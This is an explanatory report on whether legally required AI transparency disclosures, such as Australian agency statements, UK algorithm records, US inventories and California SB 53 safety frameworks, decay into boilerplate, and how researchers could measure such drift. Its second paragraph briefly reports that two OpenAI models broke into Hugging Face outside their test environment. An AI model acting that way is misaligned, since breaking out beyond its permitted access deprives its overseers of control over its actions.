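# Do mandated AI self-disclosures drift toward boilerplate over time?

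## What are mandated AI self-disclosures, and what would drift toward boilerplate look like?

A mandated AI self-disclosure is a report that an organisation publishes about its own AI systems or practices because a law or binding government policy requires it. Government agencies write some of these reports, such as a web page on how the agency uses AI or an entry in an algorithm register, a public database that lists each algorithm or AI system in use. AI developers write others, most importantly the frontier safety framework, which describes how a company will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these duties date from 2024 or later. The penalty for ignoring one ranges from nothing to a fine set as a percentage of worldwide turnover.

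An overseer is anyone who uses such a report to check up on its author, including regulators, auditors, legislators, journalists, researchers, and people whose benefit claims a model has scored. Most overseers cannot inspect the system itself, so they depend on its owner's description, in words the owner chooses. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand technical documents from model providers and to evaluate their models itself, but journalists and university researchers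 can do neither.

Governments have turned to disclosure partly because they know so little about the AI industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommended that companies publish information to standards set by policymakers and that others verify it independently, an approach it called "trust but verify". But an organisation that must publish regularly may settle on wording that satisfies the rule and annoys nobody, then reuse it with only the date changed.

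### The main duties

| Duty | Who publishes | What | Since | Updates | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian AI transparency statements | Most national government agencies, outside defence and intelligence | One statement per agency on how it uses and governs AI | 28 February 2025 | At least yearly, and after significant changes | No sanction in the Standard |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) | Central government departments, and related bodies that serve the public | One record per tool that influences decisions about the public or deals with it directly | 6 February 2024 | No fixed cycle; an updated record when a tool retires | The department must explain itself when it seeks approval for some spending |
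| US federal AI inventories | Most federal agencies, outside defence and intelligence | A list of the agency's uses of AI | December 2020 | Yearly | No fine |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | A frontier safety framework, and a report with each new model | 1 January 2026 | Framework review at least yearly | Up to $1 million per violation; only the Attorney General can sue |
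| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced models, if they sign | A framework and model reports for the AI Office; in some cases a public summary | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Framework assessment at least yearly | Fines under the AI Act |
| Dutch algorithm register (largely voluntary) | Public bodies | One entry per algorithm | December 2022 | No fixed legal cycle | Nothing |

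The Australian Government's *Standard for AI transparency statements* allows some generality by design. Agencies must give the public "clear, high-level information" but need not list individual uses of AI. According to a note at the end of the Standard, the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the scheme, failed to reach two small accounting-standards bodies until 26 March 2025. Both complied the next day. They may have had little AI to describe or already had drafts, but their speed suggests that a compliant statement need not take long to write.

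The British duty applies to each tool separately, and its official rules also allow vagueness. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a department with a sensitive tool should usually still publish a record, but may give "a broad description of the type of data" instead of naming individual data sources. A thin ATRS record may therefore reflect permitted caution as easily as indifference. The duty is weakly enforced through spending approvals. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires departments to explain how they meet the duty when they seek approval for certain riskier spending, but a request is not automatically rejected if the department answers "no".

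The American inventories are the oldest duty in the table. President Trump created them with Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, and Congress put them into statute two years later through the Advancing American AI Act. The White House budget office issued the current instructions in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires any company that is a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). An earlier version of the bill, included in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required developers to publish a safety protocol describing matters such as their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators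 dropped that phrase, and the enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no minimum level of detail. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) pointed out in November, in *Trust but Verify*, that the officials implementing the law can still decide how detailed frameworks should be. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish required documents, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or failing to follow its own framework.

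Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. Only the compliance framework is a mandated self-disclosure, so a study of the Responsible Scaling Policy is evidence about a closely related but voluntary document. Much of the research on developers' frameworks also covers voluntary documents, because they came first.

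New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting frontier AI laws built around published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine American and international schemes, some of them voluntary or still only bills, and finds that all of them include a published safety framework. California may change its own model. The state's recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards set by the state rather than the companies, but these are not yet law.

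The EU Code is hard to classify as a mandate because no provider has to sign it. The binding duties are in the AI Act, and providers can show compliance through the Code or by other means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only models that pose systemic risk. Signatories give the AI Office their full framework, but they publish a summarised version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outside reader may therefore see a general text while the regulator holds a specific one. The fines are much larger than California's. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports a maximum of 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, but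 enforcement against model providers was still to begin in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The table includes the Dutch register for contrast. Dutch public bodies fill it in largely without a legal duty, so their entries give some idea of what organisations write when disclosure isn't mandatory.

### Boilerplate and drift

Boilerplate is text so general that many organisations could publish it unchanged, so it tells the reader little about the one that did. A rough test is to replace the agency's name with another's and see whether any sentence becomes false. Specificity, the opposite quality, is the extent to which a text names particular systems, numbers, people, dates, thresholds and actions. It doesn't guarantee a useful report, because a specific text can still be wrong or dwell on trivia, but it gives an overseer something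 to check.

Literal compliance is a kind of boilerplate in which the writer answers each item of a requirement but gives almost no information, often by restating the requirement. For instance, the Australian Government requires each agency to describe its safeguards against harm to staff and the public. An agency would be complying only literally if it replied that it uses safeguards to protect staff and the public, without saying what they are.

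All of this concerns the level of informativeness, which is how much a reader can learn from a disclosure at one date. Drift is a change in that level over successive versions or years. Suppose a fictional Boat Licensing Office uses a model to rank licence applications and must publish a statement every year. The three possible histories of its passage on safeguards below show the difference between level and drift.

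| History | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic from the start | "We have safeguards to protect the public." | "We have safeguards to protect the public." | "We have safeguards to protect the public." |
| Becoming generic | "A model ranks licence applications. An officer reads every refusal. Last year officers overturned 41 of 380." | "A model helps staff to set priorities. Officers review refusals." | "We have safeguards to protect the public." |
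| Standardised but informative | "Tool: licence ranking. Refusals: 380. Read by an officer: 380. Overturned: 41." | "Tool: licence ranking. Refusals: 402. Read by an officer: 402. Overturned: 37." | "Tool: licence ranking. Refusals: 460. Read by an officer: 215. Overturned: 12." |

By 2027, the office whose statements were generic from the start and the office whose statements became generic have published the same sentence. A researcher who reads only the 2027 statements will correctly find boilerplate in both, but won't see that only the second office drifted. The two cases need different remedies. The requirement or the template probably asked for too little if the text was generic on its first day. If the text became generic later, something happened inside the office or among its readers, and a better template might not have prevented it.

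The standardised statement uses the same labels in the same order every year and is dull to read. But it shows that officers read every refusal in 2025 and 2026 and fewer than half in 2027, a drop that a legislator or an auditor would want to ask about.

Real cases are more complicated than the table suggests. A disclosure can lose value without anyone editing it. If the office had left its detailed 2025 passage online after officers stopped reading refusals, the passage would have been just as specific but false. A disclosure can also get shorter for a legitimate reason, since an office that retires its model has less to report. And disclosures can become more detailed over time if agencies learn what readers need or a new template has better questions.

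### Why sameness is not the fault

Convergence occurs when the disclosures of different organisations grow more alike in structure or content. Governments often want this, though people easily mistake it for decay. The Australian Government, in what appears to be earlier wording of its Standard, said that consistent statements "make it easier to understand and compare" how agencies approach AI. The California legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the findings that open SB 53. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, so the disclosures of a developer that takes this seriously will become more like those of its competitors.

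Shared wording can also have innocent causes. An online tracker of Australian statements labels the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* as shared with nine other agencies. The label doesn't show whether all ten have the same systems and rules, or whether nine of them didn't make the effort to write their own. Developers can also start from a shared text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) into the public domain as an example for companies, with sample language and placeholder sections. Two developers that start from it will share headings and probably whole sentences, so an overseer needs to look at what each of them put in the placeholders.

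When disclosures share a format, a reader can compare thirty of them and see which agency has no human review, or which developer tests least. If all thirty give the same empty answer, the reader learns nothing about the practices behind them. Similarity between disclosures is therefore a reason to look closer, but it proves little until someone checks whether the similarity is in the questions or the answers.

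### How much history there is

Most AI disclosure duties are too new to have produced a long series of statements. Australian agencies have had time for little more than one yearly review, and the rules have already changed. Version 2.0 of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. The first version of the Standard required agencies to cover compliance with "each requirement" of the policy, while the current version requires "an overview". An agency may therefore write less about compliance in its 2026 statement than in its 2025 statement because the Standard now requires less.

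In Britain, Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. The service issued a new version of the template that month and said it would assess over the following year whether the existing records met its aims. Because the records have no fixed update cycle, many may never get a second version to compare with the first. The first yearly reviews under SB 53 are due around January 2027, and EU enforcement against model providers is four months old. Only the American inventories have been repeated several times, and their instructions have changed too.

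The available evidence consists of studies of disclosures at a single date, a few reports that the same organisations have published repeatedly, and older disclosure regimes, such as companies' annual reports to investors, which give researchers decades of text. A single-date study can show that a disclosure is generic, but not that it became generic over time. Disclosures that score low in 2026 may have got worse, stayed the same, or even improved.

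## How can anyone measure whether a disclosure has become boilerplate?

Most of the available measures come from accounting research. Companies file more annual reports than anyone can read, so researchers use computers to count things in them. A computer can find a repeated phrase in 75,000 reports but can't determine whether it is informative. Each measure therefore detects one symptom of boilerplate and gives wrong answers in some ordinary situations.

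Suppose the fictional Boat Licensing Office has to answer this invented requirement: "Agencies must describe the measures they use to monitor AI systems and protect the public from harm." It could echo the requirement:

> We use measures to monitor AI systems and protect the public from harm.

Or it could give a specific answer:

> BoatRank ranks licence applications. In 2026 it misranked 6% of them. Priya Nair reads every refusal before we send it.

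| | Echo | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 13 | 20 |
| Three-word sequences within sentences | 11 | 14 |
| Sequences shared with the requirement (which has 15) | 8 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity to the requirement | 8 ÷ 18 = 0.44 | 0 ÷ 29 = 0 |
| Cosine similarity to the requirement | 0.83 | 0 |
| Names, numbers and dates | 0 | 4 |
| Specificity per hundred words | 0 | 20 |

### Overlap between texts

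Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of items that appear in at least one of them. For texts, the items are usually short word sequences such as "protect the public". The echo and the requirement share 8 of their 18 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.44. A researcher looking for literal compliance may prefer a simpler figure, the share of the answer's sequences that also appear in the requirement. For the echo, that is 8 of 11, or 73%.

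Cosine similarity compares word counts instead of sequences. The researcher multiplies each word's count in one text by its count in the other and adds up the products, then divides the total by the "length" of each text's list of counts, which is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The result is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Word order makes no difference, so once the software has removed grammatical endings, "officers overrule the model" and "the model overrules officers" score 1, even though they share no three-word sequence.

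Both measures detect the disclosure that echoes the requirement, but they miss a paraphrase. For example, "Our office takes care that automated tools never hurt anyone" shares no words with the requirement but gives the reader no more information than the echo.

Two organisations' disclosures may also overlap heavily for an innocent reason. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, found that many agencies list the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, so their sentences about it should look alike.

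Accounting researchers sometimes treat similarity as a virtue. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, compared each company's annual report with those of 30 companies of similar size in the same industry and used the median cosine similarity to measure comparability. They acknowledged that it is hard to tell real likeness from "making unlike things look alike". In their data, comparability rose and boilerplate fell when international accounting standards became mandatory, so reports can become more alike while containing less boilerplate.

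Jaccard similarity can also be used to compare forms. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) treated each register as a set of fields and tested whether registers launched within two years of each other shared more fields than registers launched further apart. They then repeatedly shuffled the launch dates to see how often chance alone produced as large a gap. It did so often enough that they could not claim any convergence. Such a test compares only the questions on the forms, so the answers could still be converging.

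### Phrases that most disclosers use

Lang and Stice-Lawrence measured boilerplate directly by looking for four-word phrases that appeared in at least 60% of the reports from a company's home country. They flagged any sentence containing such a phrase as possible boilerplate, then excluded sentences with phrases found in more than 80% of reports, because those phrases were mostly harmless ("as a result of") or came from regulations. A report's boilerplate score is the percentage of its words in the remaining flagged sentences.

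This measure comes close to what boilerplate means. It also allows for ordinary language, since two authors rarely use the same four-word phrase by accident. But it flags whole sentences, so it can count a useful number as boilerplate because of the phrase next to it. When Lang and Stice-Lawrence excluded flagged sentences that contained informative numbers, their conclusions held.

The upper cutoff is a bigger problem for a study of drift. Suppose 70% of agencies write "a human makes the final decision" in 2026 and 85% do so in 2027. The sentence counts as boilerplate in 2026, but in 2027 it passes the 80% cutoff and is excluded, so measured boilerplate falls because the phrase has spread. A researcher can avoid this by building one phrase list from all the years and checking the excluded phrases by hand.

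The cutoffs also vary between studies. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017), a study of the annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, uses a cutoff of 75% of all companies in a given year. Its percentages therefore can't be compared with those from the international study.

This method doesn't suit AI disclosures well. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and in a set of five documents, any phrase that three share already appears in 60% of them. Australian statements are more numerous but average only 554 words, so one flagged sentence of 20 words changes an agency's score by almost four percentage points.

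### Change from one year to the next

Comparing an organisation's disclosures with its own earlier ones addresses drift more directly than the measures so far, which compare organisations with each other. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, scored how much companies rewrote the section of the annual report in which managers discuss the year's results. The score is higher when the text is less similar to the previous year's, and it is adjusted for length because long documents tend to look alike. Dyer and colleagues used a cruder measure called stickiness, the share of words in sentences that repeat at least eight consecutive words from the previous year's report. In the median report it was 67%.

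Brown and Tucker found that companies whose circumstances had changed more also rewrote more, which is some evidence that the change score tracks real news. On its own, though, the score is a poor measure of informativeness. In the previous section's example, the office with standardised statements kept 9 of its 12 words from 2025 to 2026 and changed only three figures, but those figures were what an overseer needed. The office whose statements became generic rewrote its passage every year, so a change score would rank its disclosure as the less boilerplate of the two.

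Repetition can be deliberate. *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that American mutual funds reused roughly 80% of the language in their strategy and risk sections each year from 2011 to 2022, and it does not treat this as a sign that the system is failing. A fund has little reason to describe its strategy in new words if the strategy hasn't changed, and the same is true of an agency whose software hasn't changed.

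For developers' safety frameworks, a researcher can also compare the edits with the developer's change log and calculate the silent revision rate, the share of material changes the log leaves out.

### Names, numbers and dates

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity by using software to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and dividing by the total number of words. In one of their invented examples, a statement that a firm borrowed "$100,000 from Microsoft" is more specific than a statement that it borrowed some money from a supplier. In Dyer and colleagues' data, the median American annual report has about five such items per hundred words.

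The specific answer from the Boat Licensing Office has four items (BoatRank, 2026, 6% and Priya Nair) in 20 words, or 20 per hundred words. But the seven categories don't include software names, so a strict count finds three items, or 15 per hundred. The measure would work better for AI disclosures if it also counted system names, since the system's name is often the fact an overseer needs most.

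Hope and colleagues compared their computer-generated specificity scores with accounting students' ratings of 94 disclosures. They call the correlation of 0.51 high, but it means that the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The average rating rose steadily from the least specific fifth of the documents to the most specific, so the measure seems good enough for comparing large groups but unreliable for judging one agency.

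Measuring specificity by counting numbers, dates and proper names leads to predictable errors. "We follow Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect on 15 December 2025" would count as specific because it contains a date, but it would be true of nearly every Australian agency. Other statements would not count as specific even though they can be checked. Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, states that "We do not use AI to process claims". That sentence has no number, date or proper name, but an auditor could check it and a journalist could show if it was false.

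Added length can also lower a specificity score without removing any facts. If the Boat Licensing Office adds 20 words of platitudes to its specific answer, its specificity halves, from 20 to 10. Something like this may have happened in American annual reports. Dyer and colleagues found that the median report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013, while specificity fell by about 0.7 items per thousand words each year, from a level of around 50. Because specificity fell by only roughly a quarter while length doubled, the typical report probably held more specific items by the end, but a reader had to go through more text to find each one. A study should give both the total and the rate, because an overseer with search software cares mainly about the total, while a member of the public may care more about the rate.

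### Blank fields and missing questions

Algorithm registers contain forms, so a researcher can count the blank fields. Das and Guha calculated completion for each field as the share of eligible records with a value in it, then averaged across a register's fields. They distinguished structural omissions, where the register has no field for a fact, from reporting omissions, where the organisation leaves the field empty. The government that designs the form is responsible for the first kind, and the agency that fills it in is responsible for the second.

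Completion rates measure only how much of the requested information is filled in, so a short form has an advantage. Das and Guha compared registers on 23 types of information. The American inventory has fields for 21 of them and an average completion rate of 54.9%, while Argentina's register has fields for five and a rate of 100%. Multiplying the number of types by the completion rate gives a fairer comparison. The average American record contains about 11 or 12 of the 23 types, and the average Argentine record contains five.

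The same arithmetic can produce a false sign of drift within one register. Suppose an agency fills all eight fields of a form in 2026. In 2027 the government adds four fields on risks and appeals, and the agency fills two of them. Its completion rate drops from 100% to 83%, although it has disclosed more than before. Tracking the original eight fields separately from the new ones avoids this error.

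A completed field may contain no useful information. "Not applicable" and "see supplier" count as complete, and so does a sentence that repeats the question. The completion rate is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of fields that are informative.

### Readability scores

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and words. The Gunning Fog index, common in accounting research, is:

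Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The Fog score estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. Pan and colleagues used a similar formula, Flesch-Kincaid, which counts syllables per word. A high score can indicate that the public will struggle with a text. But Lang and Stice-Lawrence caution that Fog doesn't distinguish complicated writing from complicated facts, since a company that starts explaining its currency hedging will need longer words.

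Fog can mislead as a measure of boilerplate because empty sentences are often easy to read. The office that became generic wrote in 2025: "A model ranks licence applications. An officer reads every refusal. Last year officers overturned 41 of 380." The passage has 17 words in three sentences, and five of the words are long, so its Fog score is about 14. By 2027 the office had replaced it with "We have safeguards to protect the public", which has seven short words and a score of 2.8. A lower score means easier reading, so Fog rates the generic statement as much better, although such short passages exaggerate the effect.

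### Judging answers against a rubric

The remaining method is to have people read the disclosures. Researchers write a codebook that lists the questions and defines the possible answers, and coders apply it to every document. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded AI model documentation as "detailed" if the information was specific and usable, "mentioned" if it was vague, and "absent" if it was missing. The echo would count as "mentioned" and the specific answer as "detailed". A careful coder can also see that "An officer reads every refusal" is a factual claim, which the counting methods miss.

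Coders disagree, however, and simple percentages make them look more reliable than they are. Suppose two people sort 100 statements into generic and specific, and each calls 90 of them generic. They agree on 86. Coders who handed out the same proportions at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

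Corrected for chance, the agreement here is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, which is poor. The correction matters most when nearly everything falls into one category, as it would in a collection that is mostly boilerplate.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guesswork. It can handle more than two coders, missing ratings and ordered grades. With ordered grades, confusing "detailed" with "absent" can count as a worse error than confusing "detailed" with "mentioned". A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8. Neither statistic shows that the coders are right, since two people with the same misconception can agree perfectly.

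Language models have made it very cheap to code disclosures. Mamirov and colleagues had three of them grade the documentation of 50 AI models and took the majority vote, for less than $3 in total. Agreement among language models is only weak evidence that their grades are right, because they may all make the same mistakes. Their grades need to be checked against human grades, on a sample large enough to reveal those mistakes.

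Pan and colleagues made such a check when they used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to judge whether Australian statements met four tests of plain language. They compared its answers with one researcher's on ten documents, a very small sample, and got a kappa of 0.70. No statement in the collection passed the test for simple words and all passed the test for inclusive language, so a coder could do well on those two tests without reading anything. That agreement raises a kappa that pools all four tests. Pan and colleagues also report that GPT-5 repeatedly mistook abbreviations inside the official names of laws for unexplained jargon.

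Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a study of drift should use the same model throughout. If one model grades the 2026 statements and a stricter one grades the 2027 statements, the scores will fall even if no agency has changed its statement.

### A study that could show drift

A drift study has to follow the same organisations over time. Suppose ten agencies each score 8 for specificity in 2026, and in 2027 ten new agencies join with scores of 2. The average falls from 8 to 5 although nobody's text has changed. Dyer and colleagues checked for this effect by repeating their analysis on a constant set of companies, and the trends remained. The risk is greater in newer schemes. Nearly all the British records published by May 2025 were less than a year old, so newcomers would have dominated any average.

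With several years of scores, a researcher can separate the organisations from the years:

score of organisation *i* in year *t* = usual level of organisation *i* + change common to all organisations in year *t* + remainder

If the year terms fall for several years in a row, that would be evidence of drift. An agency that is always vague doesn't affect them, because its vagueness is counted in its own usual level. But a new rule that applies to everyone in the same year does affect them, and the equation can't separate the effect of a looser rule from that of lazier writing. The researcher can partly avoid this problem by scoring only the items that are worded the same way in the old and new rules. The results should also report the organisations that stop publishing, since leaving them out would make those that continue look typical.

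The study also needs the old texts. Agencies usually overwrite their web pages, so someone has to save each version with its date. Pan and colleagues collected 101 Australian statements in November 2025, weeks before the revised policy took effect, and released the collection. Anyone who collects the same agencies' later statements can use it as a baseline. However, two dates give only one change per agency, which may reflect chance or a new communications officer, so a third and fourth version would help a good deal.

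Coders should score all the versions with one fixed codebook, preferably in a single batch and in random order, with the dates hidden. Otherwise, coders who expect later versions to be more boilerplate may score them that way, and even conscientious coders become stricter or more lenient over the months.

The last requirement takes the most work, because the researcher has to compare the text with what the organisation did, using contracts, audit reports, case files or freedom-of-information requests. The wording alone can't show whether a detail disappeared because the writing got vaguer or because the practice changed.

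## Why might required reports turn generic, and did they in older disclosure regimes?

A required report can turn generic without anyone intending it. Its writers answer to lawyers, managers, regulators and sometimes readers, some of whom prefer vague wording while others want detail. Sociologists and economists proposed most of the explanations for why reports turn generic decades before anyone had to report on AI. Two older kinds of disclosure, website privacy policies and American companies' annual reports, provide enough text to test several of these explanations.

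### Why writers choose vague wording

Fear of liability is the most familiar explanation for generic reports. If the fictional Boat Licensing Office writes that an officer reads every refusal, a single unread refusal proves it wrong. If it writes that officers review refusals "as appropriate", the claim is almost impossible to disprove. American privacy law has created this incentive since the 1990s. Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Privacy Policies over Time* that companies mostly chose for themselves what to disclose, and the Federal Trade Commission then policed whether the disclosures were accurate. Companies could therefore lower their risk by promising little. If liability is the main cause of vagueness, wording should become vaguer after lawsuits and investigations, especially at the most exposed organisations.

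Liability can also make a report longer. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) reports that shareholders' class actions mostly accuse companies of leaving out bad news. A cautious lawyer therefore lists every risk someone might later complain about, and a serious warning ends up among many routine ones.

Lawyers and consultants also carry wording from client to client. A law firm has good reason to reuse a paragraph that a regulator has reviewed without objection. If advisers are the main cause of generic wording, disclosures from clients of the same firm should resemble each other more than they resemble those of the clients' competitors. This is hard to check because disclosures rarely say who drafted them.

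Organisations also copy each other. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field grow alike partly because laws and funders push them to, partly because their professional staff share the same training, and partly because they imitate successful peers when they don't know what to do. An official who has never seen an AI transparency statement will probably look up what a respected agency wrote. Imitation should be strongest when a duty is new, so it is more likely to make disclosures alike from the start than to make them grow alike over time. AI developers may be in this position now, since Bommasani and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency. But imitation can also spread detail, because agencies that copy a detailed statement may write detailed ones themselves.

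Another explanation comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt policies and procedures because outsiders expect them, then keep them only loosely connected to daily work so that the work can continue undisturbed. Sociologists call this decoupling. A decoupled disclosure may be specific, but we would expect it to stay much the same while practice changes, and not to match what the organisation does. None of the word-counting measures in the previous section can detect that mismatch.

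Finally, generic text now takes little effort to produce. A template supplies the headings, but until recently someone still had to write a paragraph under each. A language model can now write them all in seconds from the requirement alone. Without information about the agency, it can only produce sentences that would suit any agency. Offices that give the same requirement to the same few models will also get similar drafts, even if none of them has read another's statement.

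Language models could also make specific text easier to write. An official who supplies test results and case records can get a detailed draft with little effort, so how specific the report is depends mostly on what the official supplies. If language models do spread boilerplate, it should have increased since about 2023, particularly in small offices where staff have little time to write. The longest series of disclosures end too early to test this. The main study of annual reports stops in 2013, and the largest collection of privacy policies stops in 2019.

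### Why writers might keep the detail

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both argued that organisations can be expected to disclose even bad news voluntarily.

Suppose five suppliers sell software for ranking licence applications. Their error rates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each supplier knows its own rate. If none of them discloses its rate, a buyer assumes the average, 3%.

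1. The suppliers with rates of 1% and 2% gain by publishing, because the buyer was assuming something worse.
2. The average among the three silent suppliers is now 4%, so the supplier with a rate of 3% publishes as well.
3. The average among the remaining two is 4.5%, so the supplier with a rate of 4% publishes.
4. Only the worst supplier is still silent, and the buyer can work out why.

The same reasoning applies to vague answers. If a supplier states only that its error rate is "no more than 4%", a sceptical buyer assumes it is 4%, because a supplier with a better figure would have given it. On this view, a supplier gains nothing by being vague, so nobody needs a law to prevent it.

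The argument depends on several conditions. The buyer must know that the supplier has measured its error rate, since otherwise silence may only mean that the supplier doesn't know the rate. Lying must be impossible or carry penalties that deter it, and publishing must be cheap. The buyer must notice the silence and draw the right conclusion from it, and the supplier must care what the buyer thinks.

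Public agencies often fail the last condition, because people can't go elsewhere when an agency's silence looks suspicious. Someone whose benefit claim was scored by a model, for example, has no competing welfare office to apply to. Many agencies also fail the first condition, because outsiders don't know whether they have ever measured their models' errors. The argument applies better to frontier developers, which have customers and competitors, though few customers choose a chatbot by reading its developer's safety framework.

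Reputation and learning can improve disclosures under fewer conditions. An organisation that expects journalists to return next year has some reason to be candid this year, and officials who get the same question every month may eventually answer it in the report. If learning is strong, disclosures should become more specific over successive versions.

A duty to report can also be useful before anyone reads the report. If the Boat Licensing Office has to publish how many refusals its officers overturn, someone has to start counting them, and the count may reveal a problem that managers didn't know about. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues that record-keeping changes the work it records, and not always for the better. Its survey of 100 practitioners found evidence that staff resisted the practices that record-keeping imposed on them. An officer who must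 log every review may learn to click "reviewed" without reading the file, and the office would then regularly publish specific figures that were wrong.

### American annual reports

Annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are the best place to look for slow change because the same companies have filed them under enforceable rules for decades. Dyer and colleagues analysed 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies, covering 1996 to 2013. As discussed in the previous section, the typical report doubled in length while its names, numbers and dates became sparser.

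The typical report doubled in length, but the number of words in boilerplate sentences roughly tripled, so boilerplate's share of the report must have increased by about half. The number of words in sentences that repeated the previous year's text also roughly tripled. In 1996, the median report had 800 words in sentences that appeared elsewhere in the same document, and in 2013 it had almost 3,300. Readability rose between 1998 and 2000, probably because of the SEC's plain-English rules, and then fell every year for the rest of the period.

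To find the causes, Dyer and colleagues used software that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together. They traced most of the growth to three of the 150 topics it found. All three corresponded to new rules on valuing assets at market prices ("fair value"), on a company's internal financial controls, and on the risks facing its business.

| Topic | Words in boilerplate sentences | Words in sentences repeated from the previous year | Specific items per hundred words |
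|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 1.4 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 2.6 |
| Fair value | 36% | 84% | 1.9 |
| Everything outside compliance topics | 23% | 65% | 5.4 |

The changes in length closely match the timing of the rules. Text about fair value barely existed before 2007, then grew by nearly 4,300 words in the typical report when the new accounting standard arrived. Text about internal controls peaked at 3,900 words in 2006 and fell to about 2,100 after a new auditing standard let auditors combine two reports into one. Dyer and colleagues also checked 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which the rules on controls and risk factors didn't cover. Those reports had almost no text on either topic, and the amount didn't increase.

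A new risk section with 1.4 specific items per hundred words lowers the specificity of the whole report even if no old passage has become vaguer, so a lower average doesn't by itself show drift. Some of the apparent decay in annual reports probably came from adding new text that was less specific from the start to older text that hadn't changed. That can't have been the only cause, because specificity was already falling in the late 1990s, years before the rules took effect. Dyer and colleagues attribute virtually all the growth in length to the three topics, but together these added almost 10,000 words to a median report that grew by about 27,000. Medians of parts don't have to add up to the median of the whole, but that is a large gap.

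The figures for risk factors also show which companies write boilerplate. Companies with volatile share prices were already describing their risks before the SEC required a separate section in 2005. The companies with the steadiest share prices added the most text afterwards, and their text was more repetitive, more generic and less specific. They seem to have had little to report but had to fill the section anyway. The pattern was different for fair value disclosures. Companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, added more than twice as much text as those with few, and neither group's writing was consistently worse. A new requirement is therefore more likely to produce filler when it applies to everyone, regardless of whether they have anything to disclose.

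The study gives less support to the liability explanation. The trends remained when Dyer and colleagues accounted for each company's litigation risk, size, complexity and many other factors. Fear of liability could still have contributed, because growing caution that affected all companies equally would look like part of the general trend. The study also found a small sign of concealment: companies that made a loss included about two fewer specific items per thousand words than similar companies that made a profit.

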